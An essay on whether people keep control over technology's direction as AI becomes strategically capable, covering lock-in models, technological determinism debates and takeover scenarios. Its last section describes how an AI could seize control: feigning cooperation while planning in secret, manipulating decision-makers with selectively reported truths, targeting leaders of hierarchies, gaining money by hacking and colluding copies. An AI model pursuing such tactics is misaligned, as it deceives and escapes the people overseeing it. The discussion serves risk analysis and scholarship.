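# Whether people keep control over the direction of technology as AI systems become strategically capable

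## Technological trajectories and what it means to control one

A technological trajectory is the path of successive improvements along which a technology develops, including which alternatives people drop on the way. Petrol cars, for example, gained better engines, gearboxes and fuels over a century, while most engineers stopped improving steam cars. Scholars have long disagreed about who or what sets such a path. Some point to inventors and their employers, some to customers or governments, and some to a logic in the technology itself that people merely carry out. An AI system that plans, persuades and invents better than any person might also decide what to build next. Whether people would still direct the technology depends on what keeps it on its path, which people would have to make the decisions, and what they must be able to do to count as being in control.

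### How a path forms

The Italian economist Giovanni Dosi proposed the idea of technological trajectories in 1982, while arguing against two explanations of technical progress. In the demand-pull explanation, firms supply what buyers want. In the technology-push explanation, scientists and engineers find out what is possible and the economy takes what they offer. According to *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*, the STEPS Centre's short summary of his article, Dosi objected that demand-pull treats progress as picking one technology from a set of existing options, and that technology-push leaves out economic activity.

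Dosi's alternative drew on Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, who had described how scientists in a settled field share a "paradigm" that they use to judge what a good question looks like. Dosi proposed that engineers have technological paradigms, each consisting of a shared model of the artefact and the problems that follow from it. People who design microprocessors agree on roughly what a microprocessor is, so they work on making it compute more and take up less space. The trajectory is the series of improvements that results when thousands of engineers work on the same problems for years.

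A paradigm also excludes alternatives. Engineers are trained on the existing model, and their tools and their employers' factories are built around it, so they seldom propose or even consider a distant alternative. In Dosi's account, economic and institutional forces help determine which paradigm takes hold, which leaves people room to choose, but mostly before a paradigm is established.

Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter had reached a similar idea five years earlier. They wanted a theory of innovation that policymakers could use, and they thought it had to explain why some industries innovate so much more than others. According to AcaWiki's summary of their 1977 article, *In search of useful theory of innovation*, they described innovation as a search with uncertain results, taking place among institutions that select some results and discard the rest. They called the recurring directions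 of this search "natural trajectories". The word "natural" can mislead because it suggests a path that would have come about whatever people did.

Both theories leave engineers an active role. Dosi and Nelson (2009), in *Technical Change and Industrial Dynamics as Evolutionary Processes*, call technological advance evolutionary because many efforts compete at once and much of the selection among them happens afterwards. They trace the idea to Bernard de Mandeville, who wrote in 1714 that the great warships of his day owed less to genius than to generations of builders of ordinary ability. But they say technological advance differs from biological evolution because mutations are blind, whereas engineers have purposes and know enough to rule out many designs before building them. Engineers still cannot accurately forecast how their efforts will turn out.

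A footnote in the same chapter describes the *Vasa*, a seventeenth-century Swedish warship that sank almost at once because the king had interfered with its design. The king influenced what the shipyard built, but he could not make it float. In this sense, controlling a trajectory always means choosing among technologies that work, and people do not lose control just because physics rules out a technology they want.

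People may also control one aspect of a technology and not another. Its pace is how fast improvements arrive. Its direction is which improvements arrive, and so which alternatives engineers abandon. Its use is what people do with the result. A country that licenses drivers and enforces speed limits controls how cars are used but not what fuel they burn. A government that halves a field's research budget slows the field but may not change its direction. In AI, a pause in training affects pace and a ban on automated hiring decisions affects use, but neither determines what kind of system developers build afterwards. Some policies combine these aspects. Differential technological development, for example, changes direction by speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.

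### A model of lock-in

The economist W. Brian Arthur modeled how a technological direction can become hard to change even though nobody imposed it. He gave an early version of the model in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). Arthur recounts in *Increasing Returns* that four journals rejected the paper over six years before the *Economic Journal* published it in 1989.

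In Arthur's model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Adopters arrive one at a time, choose immediately, and keep their choice. Half of them lean towards A and half towards B, and they arrive in random order. Each adoption makes a technology more attractive to the next adopter, for example because users' experience leads to better versions. Economists call this increasing returns. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* reproduces the model's payoff table, in which an adopter's return from a technology is a fixed amount reflecting taste, plus a further amount for each earlier adopter of that technology.

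Suppose that each kind of adopter values its favourite technology 2 units more than the other, and that each earlier adoption of a technology adds 0.1 to its value. When A is 20 adoptions ahead, its lead exactly offsets the preference of an adopter who leans towards B. When A is 21 ahead, it offers that adopter 0.1 more than B does, so they choose A against their own taste. Those who lean towards A were already choosing it, so from this point everyone chooses A, and each choice lengthens the lead and makes A more attractive to the next adopter. This is lock-in, a state in which a technology's lead is so large that any single adopter would be worse off switching to an alternative.

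Before lock-in, each arrival is equally likely to move the lead up or down by one. The lead starts at zero, and lock-in occurs when it reaches 21 in either direction. The average number of steps a fair random walk takes to get that far is the square of the distance, so lock-in takes 21 × 21 = 441 adoptions on average. This assumes that an adopter who faces an exact tie follows their own taste. If tied adopters toss a coin instead, the average drops to about 414. Individual markets vary widely, with some locking in within the first hundred adoptions and others still open after a thousand.

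An observer who knew everyone's preferences could predict that one technology would take the whole market, but not which one. Each has an even chance, and the order in which adopters arrive determines the winner. A small early lead matters a lot, because a technology that gets 7 adoptions ahead while the market is open has a two-in-three chance of winning.

People's preferences do matter in the model when they lean one way. If 55 adopters in every 100 favour A, the walk drifts towards A, and A wins more than 98 times in 100. Problems arise if preferences later change. Arthur thought that the most common case in practice was one where people adopt a technology for good reasons, but by the time conditions change, users and the surrounding machinery have adapted to it.

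The subsidy needed to bring B back grows with A's lead. When the lead has just reached 21, an adopter who leans towards B does better with A by 0.1, so a subsidy of just over 0.1 would win that person back. But this only reopens the contest. The next adopter is as likely to lean towards A, which would raise the lead to 22 and the subsidy needed to just over 0.2. If nobody intervenes for 79 adoptions after the lead reaches 21, it grows to 100, and winning back the same kind of adopter takes just over 8. Getting everyone to choose B costs more, because the subsidy must also outweigh the preference of those who lean towards A.

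| A's lead | Subsidy that wins back adopters who prefer B | Subsidy that wins over all adopters | Total paid until B leads without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | just over 0.1 | just over 4.1 | about 86, to 42 adopters |
| 50 | just over 3 | just over 7 | about 249, to 71 adopters |
| 100 | just over 8 | just over 12 | about 726, to 121 adopters |

The figures in the last column are for a payer who cannot tell the two kinds of adopter apart and who lowers the subsidy as A's lead shrinks. Waiting while the lead grows a little under fivefold, from 21 to 100, makes reversing it more than eight times as expensive.

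Arthur calls an outcome flexible if an arbitrarily small change in returns, made at any stage, would still alter somebody's later choice. Outcomes under increasing returns are not flexible in this sense, and he concludes that marginal taxes and subsidies cannot shift a market that has locked in. This conclusion applies only to small measures. A large enough payment can shift the market however far ahead the leading technology is, and so can an authority that is able to move everyone at once. Arthur gives the example of an island where drivers must settle on one side of the road. Once they have, no modest inducement to individual drivers would get them to change sides. Sweden, however, moved all its traffic from the left to the right on a single day in 1967. A government can therefore still be able to change a path that adopters would not leave individually, though at some expense.

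Arthur said in 1983 that it remained to be shown how much of the real economy behaves like this. Some technologies become more expensive as they spread. Hydroelectric power, for example, uses up the best dam sites first, so it ends up sharing the market with other sources, and modest subsidies remain effective. Two technologies can also coexist if the gains from experience level off.

Arthur's car example is suggestive but unproved. Petrol cars seem to have gained their decisive edge in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better than the steam cars of the day and large manufacturers such as Ransom Olds switched to them. Later engineering studies led Arthur to think that steam might have been the better technology if it had been developed as much as petrol. Nobody can check this directly, because steam never received that development.

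Arthur also assumed that both technologies were open to all, with no owner to set prices or campaign for adoption, and that adopters neither waited nor tried to guess which technology would win. AI developers, however, own their systems and promote them. Arthur suspected that expectations would usually make lock-in worse, since even a poorly founded belief that one standard will prevail can make it prevail. An actor who could supply a few early adoptions, or just a convincing forecast, would have far more influence over the outcome than they could get from the same effort later.

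### Early ignorance and late cost

Arthur advised governments with a clear favourite among competing technologies to tilt the process at the outset. The British scholar David Collingridge had already explained in 1980 why such advice is hard to follow, a problem known as Collingridge's dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people can change its course cheaply but do not yet know what its effects will be. By the time they know, the technology is so embedded in the economy that changing course is slow and expensive.

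Arthur wrote that timing is all-important under increasing returns, but that the eventual returns to a technology may be hard to determine and exploring many unknown paths has obvious costs. In the worked example, a regulator who acts when the lead is 7 needs only a small push but has little experience of either technology to go on, while one who waits until the lead is 100 can learn from a hundred or more users but faces a bill of 726.

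People can respond to the dilemma in two ways. They can learn about a technology's effects sooner, or they can keep later changes easy, for instance by insisting on common standards or paying to maintain an alternative technology. An AI system that forecast the effects of new technologies well would reduce the early ignorance, but if AI also greatly sped up adoption, people would have less time to act on the forecasts.

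### What counts as control, and whose

People control a trajectory, in the sense used here, when two conditions hold. The path would differ if their considered wishes differed, and they can still revise it later. The first condition can hold without the second. In Arthur's market with 55 adopters in 100 favouring A, the first is met because the outcome depends heavily on what people want at the start. The second fails once A has locked in, because even though they may all come to prefer B, none of them would be better off switching alone.

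People control the direction of technology if it depends on their wishes, even if they do not command every detail. A patient controls the course of their treatment without performing the surgery, provided that a different decision by the patient would have led to a different operation. Similarly, people could let AI systems do nearly all the work of invention and still control its direction. Control does not guarantee a good result, since people can keep choosing badly.

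The word "considered" is there to account for manipulation, which is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. If an AI system manipulated the public into wanting what it already planned to build, the outcome would match the public's wishes. But with accurate information and time to think, people might have wanted something else, and the system would have built the same thing regardless. The public would have lost control, and an opinion poll would not detect it. Persuasion is a broader term for changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether honest or not, and honest persuasion can leave control intact.

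Whether people control the direction of technology also depends on which people we mean. Humanity as a whole has no procedure for making joint decisions about technology. Governments do, and they can fund, tax, forbid and coordinate, but only within their borders or by agreement with one another. Firms decide which products to build, within limits set by what competitors do and what customers will buy. Within firms, a few founders, executives and senior researchers may decide a great deal.

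We can infer little about control at one of these levels from control at another. If the head of one company chose a technology's direction and could reverse the choice, that person would control it, but almost nobody else would. Equally, every firm may control its own projects while competition pushes the whole industry in a direction that none of them would have chosen. The claim that "people" have kept control may therefore mean only that some person's wishes still decide the direction, or it may mean that the wishes of most of those affected influence it. Evidence for the weaker claim is much easier to find, but it does not establish the stronger one.

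### Strategic capability and the means to use it

Strategic capability is skill at modelling the world, planning, and acting among other agents to bring about chosen outcomes. An AI system would need it to remove a technological trajectory from human control against people's will, because it would have to achieve its aims among people who wanted something else. Neither skill at inventing nor skill at planning is enough on its own. A chess program plans many moves ahead, but it has no model of anything beyond the board, including the people who might switch it off.

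*Not all capabilities will be created equal*, a post by the user benwr on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI risk, proposes strategic skill as the milestone to watch. The post argues that the usual milestones, such as artificial general intelligence, are badly suited to marking a point of no return because they are designed to be neutral about which capabilities matter. An AI system that cannot solve a Rubik's cube by hand, for example, can pay or persuade somebody who can. The post focuses on the skills of leading chief executives, military officers and statesmen: predicting how individuals and groups will behave, persuading and manipulating them, delegating, building coalitions, and pursuing plans over years while adapting to changing circumstances.

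The post sets its threshold at agents that are better than the best groups of humans at strategic action in the real world. This is a demanding test, since a government or a large company can draw on far more knowledge than any member has. A commenter pointed out that the threshold might rise as fast as AI systems improve, because people equipped with capable systems become better strategists themselves. The author accepted this as possible in principle but doubted that it would solve the problem, because AI systems could use many of the same aids. The post also claims that existential risks would probably follow soon after agents reach human level in strategy. It offers little argument for this and no measurements, and the author concedes that the milestone is still vague.

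In another exchange under the post, a commenter imagined a small agent running on a laptop with little money to spend, and assumed that humanity would survive it however skilled it was. The author replied that such an agent would not count as strategically superhuman, since the definition already includes the resources needed to rival the most capable groups of people. That is consistent, but it makes it harder to tell from tests whether a system meets the definition. A simulated negotiation can show that a system has skill, but not that it has money, computing power, access to other machines, legal authority or anybody's trust. It is therefore better to define strategic capability as skill alone and to ask separately what means a system has for using it.

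Strategic ability and resources are connected, because a good strategist is good at acquiring resources. An AI system might gain them itself, through trade, persuasion or theft. People might also hand them over because the system does the job better or more cheaply than they do.

Four views of the future of control differ on these points. The first is that nobody has ever steered technology, because technologies and their users shape each other in a process no one directs, so AI has little control to take away. The second is that AI systems able to out-plan and out-persuade people will take over the steering and build what suits their own goals. The third is a fear that people will gradually lose control without any seizure of power, by delegating one decision after another to AI systems. The fourth is that people will keep control, because they hold the resources and the legal authority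 and can use capable AI systems for their own ends.

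## The view that nobody steers technology

The view that nobody has ever steered technology is a form of technological determinism, which holds that technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Determinists accept that people invent things and decide whether to use them, but doubt that technology would have followed a very different path if people had wanted something else. They therefore doubt that the first condition for control has ever held.

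### Autonomous technology and its critics

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul developed one of the best-known versions of this view in the 1950s. According to Shaw Garlock in *Contemporary Approaches for the Study of Technology and Society*, Ellul defined "la technique" as the totality of methods that people arrive at rationally and that are absolutely efficient. Ellul thought people still choose, but under pressure, because rejecting the most efficient method puts them at a disadvantage. The American political theorist Langdon Winner later described technology as autonomous. He stressed that inventions have unintended effects, and that a society that keeps inventing risks drifting from one such effect to the next.

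A later generation of sociologists and historians, known as social constructivists, replied that nobody had ever seen this autonomous technology at work. When they studied particular inventions, they found people with interests and ideas arguing over what to build. Early bicycle makers, for example, had competing ideas of what a bicycle should be, and some of their designs were dead ends. Many constructivists also thought that calling technological change inevitable discourages citizens from imagining alternatives and gives the people who make harmful choices an excuse.

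Close study can show that people made the decisions, but it cannot easily show what would have happened if they had decided differently. If one firm had rejected a profitable machine, a competitor might have bought it a year later and taken the first firm's customers. A historian who studied only the first firm would see a free choice and miss the pressure from competitors.

### Competition as the mechanism

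Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, tried to reconcile the two sides in a 2015 paper by separating several claims that critics had lumped together as determinism. He went through them again in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation focused on the risks of advanced AI.

The mildest claim, which he calls technological politics, is that people pursue political goals through what they build. The long, straight boulevards of Paris, for instance, made it easier for cavalry to reach a riot. Somebody is steering in this case, though the people who live with the result may have had no say. Technological momentum is the inertia of a system in which people have invested money and effort, such as a city built around cars. It resembles lock-in and mainly takes away people's ability to change course later. Winner's point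 about unintended consequences is separate, since it implies that the outcome follows neither a plan nor a fixed logic. The most ambitious claim is that some trends continue for decades or centuries whoever is in charge, such as the rising speed of transport or the regular growth in transistor density known as Moore's law.

Dafoe noticed that scholars who study daily decisions tend to become constructivists, while those who study centuries tend to become determinists. He thinks both can be right at their own scale, and compares them to scientists who study waves. Some explain ripples by the wind and others by thrown rocks, and both groups laugh at a colleague who says that the Moon moves the sea. The colleague has found a real pattern, the tides, but still has to explain how the Moon causes them.

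Dafoe attributes the historical pattern to military and economic competition. This is his reply to an older argument against determinism, which held that a new technology only creates an option that nobody has to take. Many groups may ignore a new technology at first, but if one group gains wealth or military strength from it, the others must eventually adopt it too or lose resources to that group. Dafoe describes selection at several levels. What one person builds in a workshop depends mostly on that person's ideas, but a way of life that is to last and spread must also support itself economically, survive competition from its neighbours and avoid exhausting its environment. Where these pressures are weak, people's ideas and politics decide the outcome, as the constructivists say.

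Dafoe's main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from the early seventeenth century. He says the government gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, and they eventually lost the skill. He overstates the loss, since Japanese smiths went on making matchlocks, but the country did fall far behind Western weaponry. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannon and said he would return with more ships. Within fifteen years the regime had fallen, and the new government began learning Western industry. Japan's rulers had set their own direction for two centuries, but they could do so only until a stronger power decided to interfere.

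Few cases are this clear, because governments and firms usually anticipate competition. Dafoe compares them to aircraft designers, who test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of waiting for a crash. This foresight makes his theory more plausible but harder to test. Dafoe acknowledges that it may be difficult to tell whether a government is modernising because it fears its neighbours or because it admires them.

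His present view gives people more control than the Japanese example suggests. He told 80,000 Hours that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, although the fear of losing ground to an adversary can still drive reform. He also thinks that much depends on the ideas and character of a few individuals at turning points in history, which is partly why he left his post as director of a research centre to advise DeepMind's leaders. As a DeepMind employee he has an interest in believing this, but it is consistent with his theory, because competition could determine what spreads over a century even if a few people determine what happens in a particular year.

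Dafoe thinks effort has little lasting effect where the market would soon have produced the same thing. Researchers who cared about safety developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers. Dafoe suggests that without them it might have arrived about two years later, because companies needed it to make usable products. He therefore favours work that companies would not do in time, such as research on AI systems that hide their aims from their developers. He also recommends asking what a large new infrastructure will commit people to before they pay for it.

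### How fast competition closes a choice

Dafoe's mechanism leaves less freedom the faster adopters pull ahead. Suppose that economies that adopt a technology grow by 3% a year, while those that abstain grow by 2%. The adopters' size relative to the abstainers' then increases by just under 1% a year, so it doubles in about 71 years. If the adopters grow by 12% instead, it doubles in about 7.4 years.

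Countries that abstain from a technology may be able to hold out even after their rivals have doubled in size relative to them. Suppose that a country protected by the sea, as Japan was, can resist until its rivals have grown sevenfold relative to it. If the country grows at 2% a year, that takes about 199 years when its rivals grow at 3%, but only about 21 years when they grow at 12%. These rates are illustrative, not estimates for Japan or for AI. If AI did raise growth this much, the people who decided to do without it would probably live to see their decision overturned.

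The calculation omits most of what people can do about competition. If everybody abstains under a treaty, nobody falls behind. The growth gap then determines how closely the parties must watch one another. A country that cheated unnoticed for five years would gain about 5% on the others if adopters grew at 3% a year and abstainers at 2%, but about 60% if adopters grew at 12%. Sanctions are also more effective when the gap is small. Sanctions that cut adopters' growth by one percentage point would remove the whole advantage in the first case. In the second, they would only lengthen the time adopters take to double in size relative to abstainers from 7.4 years to 8.2.

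The model also leaves out harms that fall on everyone. If the technology brought a 1% risk each year of a catastrophe that would ruin adopters and abstainers alike, the chance of ruin over 71 years would be about 51%. Adopters would still keep their relative advantage, so competition would favour adoption, and everyone could end up with a technology they would all have voted against.

Economic size does not translate directly into power. A small country with nuclear weapons can deter a much larger one. Countries that abstain from a technology may also share, through trade, in the growth of those that adopt it.

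Some evidence supports Dafoe's account of how competition works. The political scientist Helen Milner found that competition between states has a "temporally causal" effect on technology adoption, meaning roughly that changes in competition come first and help predict adoption. She also linked governments' policies for promoting new technology to concern about rising competition. But the pressure can take a long time to build. Ding and Dafoe argue in *Engines of power* that technologies with very general uses, such as steam engines, electricity and computers, affect military strength broadly but with a delay, partly because the gains come indirectly through productivity. If AI follows the same pattern, governments may have more time to agree on rules than the growth rates alone suggest.

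### The Mechanize essay

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) apply determinism to AI with few of Dafoe's reservations. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, and say that people can put barriers in its way but only delay its arrival. They founded Mechanize, a company that sells automation, and the essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs there.

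The essay argues that people discover the "tech tree", the order in which inventions depend on earlier ones, rather than design it. It offers two kinds of evidence. First, independent inventors often reach the same result at about the same time. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult, on opposite sides of the Atlantic, both worked out the modern process for smelting aluminium in 1886, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Second, isolated societies develop similar technologies and institutions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had irrigation, currency, bureaucrats and professional armies, although their civilisation had developed separately from Europe's for over 10,000 years.

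Simultaneous invention supports this view less than it seems to. Bell and Gray both worked on telegraphs, and engineers who share a paradigm in Dosi's sense will often solve the same problem at about the same time. That shows that the next step on an existing path was ready to be taken, but not that people had to be on that path. Barnett and colleagues also point out that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in 2023, only two years after the necessary computing power became available around 2020. Dafoe makes a similar argument about AI in general, that ideas about neural networks depended on cheap computing. Once any doctoral student could afford to experiment, somebody would probably have found them. This supports the claim that there are limits on when a breakthrough can happen, but somebody still had to be looking for it. The comparison with the Aztecs is a better test, because they could not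 have learned from Europe.

Barnett and colleagues then argue that people do not control the direction of technology. They accept that governments have held back nuclear power, but they say this was easy because other fuels do the same job. Governments have had much less success against technologies with no close substitute. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. The United States classified strong encryption software as a munition in the 1990s, but within five years it had spread around the world.

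The last step of the argument concerns AI that replaces workers. A person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room to clean it, but a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. The writers expect this advantage to apply to almost every job, so any country that refused full automation would fall far behind. They conclude that the only real choice is whether to speed up automation or wait for others to do so.

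The earlier steps alone do not establish this conclusion, which also assumes that full replacement is feasible and overwhelmingly productive, that no group of countries could agree to limit it, and that the limits would fail if they did. The encryption case shows that it is hard to stop people from copying software, but not that it is equally hard to restrict technologies that need scarce chips and large power supplies.

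### Engineers as sources of mutation

The computer scientist Edward Lee also doubts that people steer technology, but for a different reason. He rejects what he calls digital creationism, the belief that every feature of a technology results from somebody's deliberate decision. He quotes the French philosopher Alain on the fishing boats of Brittany. Builders copied the boats that came back, and bad boats sank before anybody could copy them, so in a sense the sea designed the boats. Lee thinks software engineers, like the boat builders, mostly supply mutations. He says the programming languages, libraries and other tools they use affect the result more than all their deliberate decisions do.

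In Lee's account, technology and society also change each other, a process he calls coevolution. He answers "not really" to the question of whether people are in control. Facebook changed its users, who then changed Facebook, and teenagers may have shaped it more than its engineers did. If people had been willing to pay for social networks, companies might have written very different software. Lee thinks privacy laws have achieved little because they target only companies, while users keep giving up their privacy even when this is written in the terms. He wants governments to nudge both technology and culture with incentives and penalties, and schools to teach people what the products do.

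Lee overstates how blind the process is, since engineers can reject many designs in advance, as Dosi and Nelson pointed out. People can also choose a direction without knowing what they will find. Lee cites the fact that ChatGPT's abilities surprised even experts, but its developers had still chosen to train large language models.

Lee agrees with Barnett and colleagues that people have little control over technology, but they disagree about nearly everything else. Barnett and colleagues predict that societies will end up with the same technologies whatever they do. In Lee's account, people's actions change the options available to them, so the same society might have ended up with quite different technologies. If Lee is right, a small intervention could have large effects, though perhaps not the intended ones. Evidence for one view can therefore count against the other. For example, each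 case of independent inventors converging on one design makes it less likely that users and accidents determine where technology goes.

### Can evidence count against determinism?

Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, accuses Mechanize of making a claim that no evidence could refute. He points out that Mechanize's essay first claims that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in the same order, whatever people choose, but later narrows this to technologies that offer quick and overwhelming advantages. A determinist can then say that any technology people decline, such as human cloning, had too small or too slow an advantage, and treat the adoption of any other as proof that its advantage was decisive. Drago also has a commercial interest, since his company, Workshop Labs, builds AI models that work for individual people to help them keep competing in an automated economy.

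The charge is fair to the essay, but a determinist can answer it by specifying a clear test in advance. Suppose trials showed that a technology doubled output per worker, and any country could afford to adopt it alone, but none did for fifty years. Dafoe's mechanism would then have failed the test. The determinist would have to measure the advantage in the trials, before anybody knew whether the technology would spread. Barnett and colleagues propose no such test.

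Drago also offers counterexamples from history. The peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but never on carts. The Incas loaded cargo onto llamas but did not harness them to wagons. Some historians attribute this to a lack of suitable draught animals, but Drago answers that people could have pushed wheelbarrows. The ancient Greeks built a mechanical computer for astronomy, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century. The Romans made a concrete that later builders could not reproduce for nearly two millennia.

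These cases weaken the claim that every society develops technologies in the same order, but they are much weaker evidence that people steered technology. Europe forgot how to make Roman concrete without anyone deciding that it should. Drago also grants that going without the wheel held civilisations back, so a determinist of Dafoe's kind can reply that isolation protected them, as the sea protected Japan, until the Spanish arrived with their own technology.

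Drago makes a better case with the recent history of AI, which moved quickly because particular people made decisions the market did not require. Google published the design of the transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, when it could have kept the design secret. OpenAI began as a non-profit with donors who expected no return. Drago claims that such decisions brought general AI decades closer. This is a guess, and a determinist can reply that falling computing costs would have led others to the same methods. But if the decisions changed the date by even ten years, people had considerable influence over the pace.

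He also finds it odd that a company would recruit people to bring about something inevitable, and compares Mechanize to Marx, who called revolution a law of history but also wrote a pamphlet urging workers to start one. This objection is weaker, since an outcome can be inevitable because enough people will always be willing to work towards it, and a company may still want to get there first.

A fixed outcome can also leave important things undecided. *Water Above the Ocean*, an essay by a self-described technodeterminist, gives the example of the British Empire, which was probably bound to break up because of the cost of running it. But America left through a war, Canada and Australia withdrew slowly and peacefully, and hundreds of thousands of people died when India became independent. Barnett and colleagues themselves accept that people can delay a technology. A delay of twenty years could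 decide who owns it, what laws govern it and how much its makers understand about it.

### Whether collective choice can grow

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit raises a different objection. He argues that even if determinism describes the past accurately, it assumes that humanity's ability to act together stays the same. He thinks that humanity, though not yet a well-coordinated agent, is slowly becoming more of one, and that a civilisation able to form and carry out intentions could choose which technologies to develop. He sees a race between people who build tools for coordination and people who build AI that makes human labour worthless.

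Dafoe's remark that military competition has declined gives this some support, because it means the pressure behind his mechanism varies. But Kulveit does not show that coordination is improving fast enough. One critic replied that such a change might take a century or more, while the consequences of AI may arrive within decades. If countries that wait thirty years for better institutions grow at 2% a year while others grow at 12%, they would fall behind by a factor of about sixteen. The determinist's best reply is therefore that coordination will come too late, though that prediction could be wrong.

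Belief in inevitability may slow such coordination. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses US Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024, in which an NVIDIA executive told senators that the genie was already out of the bottle. Senator Richard Blumenthal said he did not think development would be paused, despite calls to do so. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) finds a similar story in essays by leaders of AI companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which present advanced AI as where humanity was already heading. This story leaves out the bets on particular methods and the enormous investments behind them. A senator who expects every pause to fail has little reason to propose one, and Arthur's work on competing technologies suggests how such an expectation can become partly self-fulfilling.

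People who don't sell AI also express this belief. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) finds deterministic language in the investor Marc Andreessen's pro-technology writing, in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's warnings of extinction, and in the research institute DAIR's work on inequality. The label "deterministic" fits the last two less well, because both call for changes they presumably think are possible. A prediction of disaster unless people act gives them a reason to act, whereas Barnett and colleagues predict the same outcome whether or not people act.

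### What AI could take if nobody steers

Determinists are right that some limits hold whatever people want. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) credits them with drawing attention to physical and energy constraints that future AI systems will almost certainly face, but objects that they understate how much institutions and interests shape a technology's development. Even if competition did determine most past technology, people could still have substantial control to lose as AI advances. In Dafoe's account, people had some freedom wherever competition was weak or slow, and Japan's rulers used that freedom to forgo a technology for two centuries. If AI caused competition to penalize such a choice within two decades, people would lose much of that freedom even if no AI system had any aims of its own.

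Competition would also constrain an AI system that took over decisions from people. As long as it had serious rivals, it would have to adopt whatever made those rivals stronger, so it might steer technology no more than governments do now. An AI system or a group of people with no serious rivals could choose a path that made it weaker and keep to it, and Dafoe's mechanism would give no reason to expect otherwise.

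## The view that more capable AI systems will take over the steering

Some people expect AI systems to become so much better at making decisions that control over the direction of technology will pass to them, whether or not anyone intends it. Unlike the determinists, they believe that technology can be steered, but they fear that people will not be the ones steering it.

### From better decisions to control

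AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*, a wiki page by a group that studies the long-term effects of AI, breaks this expectation into five steps ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster):

1. AI systems become much better than people at making decisions.
2. People therefore hand most decisions to AI systems, wherever competence matters.
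3. AI systems also make decisions that nobody gave them, because their skill allows them to manipulate situations.
4. Once AI systems make most decisions, people no longer control the future.
5. A future that people do not control will be bad by human standards.

AI Impacts draws an analogy with driving. If cars soon drive themselves better than people can, few people will drive, and AI systems could similarly take over wherever people now use their judgement. These systems might make better decisions, or only faster or cheaper ones.

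On this view, people could lose control in two ways. They might delegate decisions to AI systems, the way a passenger gives a self-driving car only a destination. Or AI systems might influence decisions by changing the circumstances in which people make them. Suppose a firm uses an AI system only to schedule deliveries and is choosing between two possible sites for its next factory. The system has no authority over that choice, but if it made deliveries to one site run late every week, the managers might choose the other and believe the decision was theirs.

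People may delegate decisions to an AI system that has no ambition to control them, and even to a mediocre system if it is cheap enough. To gain decisions by manipulation, a system must be good at strategy and have an aim that the outcome serves. Delegation can still make manipulation easier. AI Impacts quotes the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who describes AI assistants that bias the information they give their users, exploit their emotions and receive more and more important tasks, until they effectively control large corporations. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, also from AI Impacts, gives a shorter version of the argument that relies on delegation alone.

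### Bostrom's list of superpowers

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the first systematic account of the skills involved. He listed six "superpowers", according to *Superintelligence 8*, a summary written for an online reading group. Intelligence amplification is skill at making oneself more intelligent, and strategizing is skill at reaching distant goals against opposition. Social manipulation is skill at winning support and getting people to act as the system wants. The other three are hacking, technology research, which can produce weapons and surveillance, and economic productivity, which brings in money.

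Bostrom counts an AI system as having one of these superpowers only if its ability in that area substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. But a system might not need all six at the start, because it could use one to acquire another. For instance, a system that was outstanding at AI research could give itself social skills.

In Bostrom's takeover scenario, researchers build a system that helps to improve itself and eventually does most of that work. The system then plans in secret while pretending to cooperate, and acts on its plan openly only when it is ready. If this happened, the system would appear helpful for as long as people could still intervene.

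Bostrom inferred the importance of intelligence partly from the history of our species, which came to dominate the others after what he considered a small gain in mental ability. The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that brains had grown much more in size and complexity before humans appeared, without bringing such power. He asked whether a supercomputer might be to a person as an elephant is to a mouse. One member of the reading group added that people's abilities have grown enormously over the past 20,000 years without a matching change in their intelligence, because each generation built on the knowledge of the last. This suggests that even a brilliant system would need tools, partners and time, although AI systems learn from the same accumulated knowledge and can pass on what they learn much faster.

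### Means of influence

An AI system could influence people through the information and advice it gives them. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, suggest that a system might nudge someone choosing between two actions towards the one that suits its plan. It could do this without saying anything false. If a minister asked it to compare two energy programmes, it could choose to report five real problems with one and only two with the other.

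Persuasion can fail, however, and a person who notices the attempt may raise the alarm. Bengio and colleagues therefore think a system might build trust before it tried to manipulate anyone. They also think superhuman persuasion, if AI systems achieve it, would be most dangerous where power is concentrated, because the leader of a strict hierarchy can direct everyone below. If each attempt carries an independent 5% risk of exposure, approaching a dictator carries a 5% risk, while approaching 20 committee members one by one carries a risk of about 64%.

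An AI system with money could pay people and companies to do what it could not do itself, and they would not have to know why. It might also gain money or influence by hacking other people's computers. But people can respond to an AI system's wealth by changing the rules. When one member of the reading group imagined a trading system that accumulated trillions of dollars, another replied that the world would shut down its stock markets rather than tolerate such dominance.

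A developer with enough computing power to train a system can also run many copies of it at once. A human conspiracy becomes more fragile as it gains members, but copies with the same goals would have little reason to betray one another. Bengio and colleagues think even AI systems with different goals might cooperate more easily than people do, since they can communicate quickly and may be able to inspect one another's inner workings.

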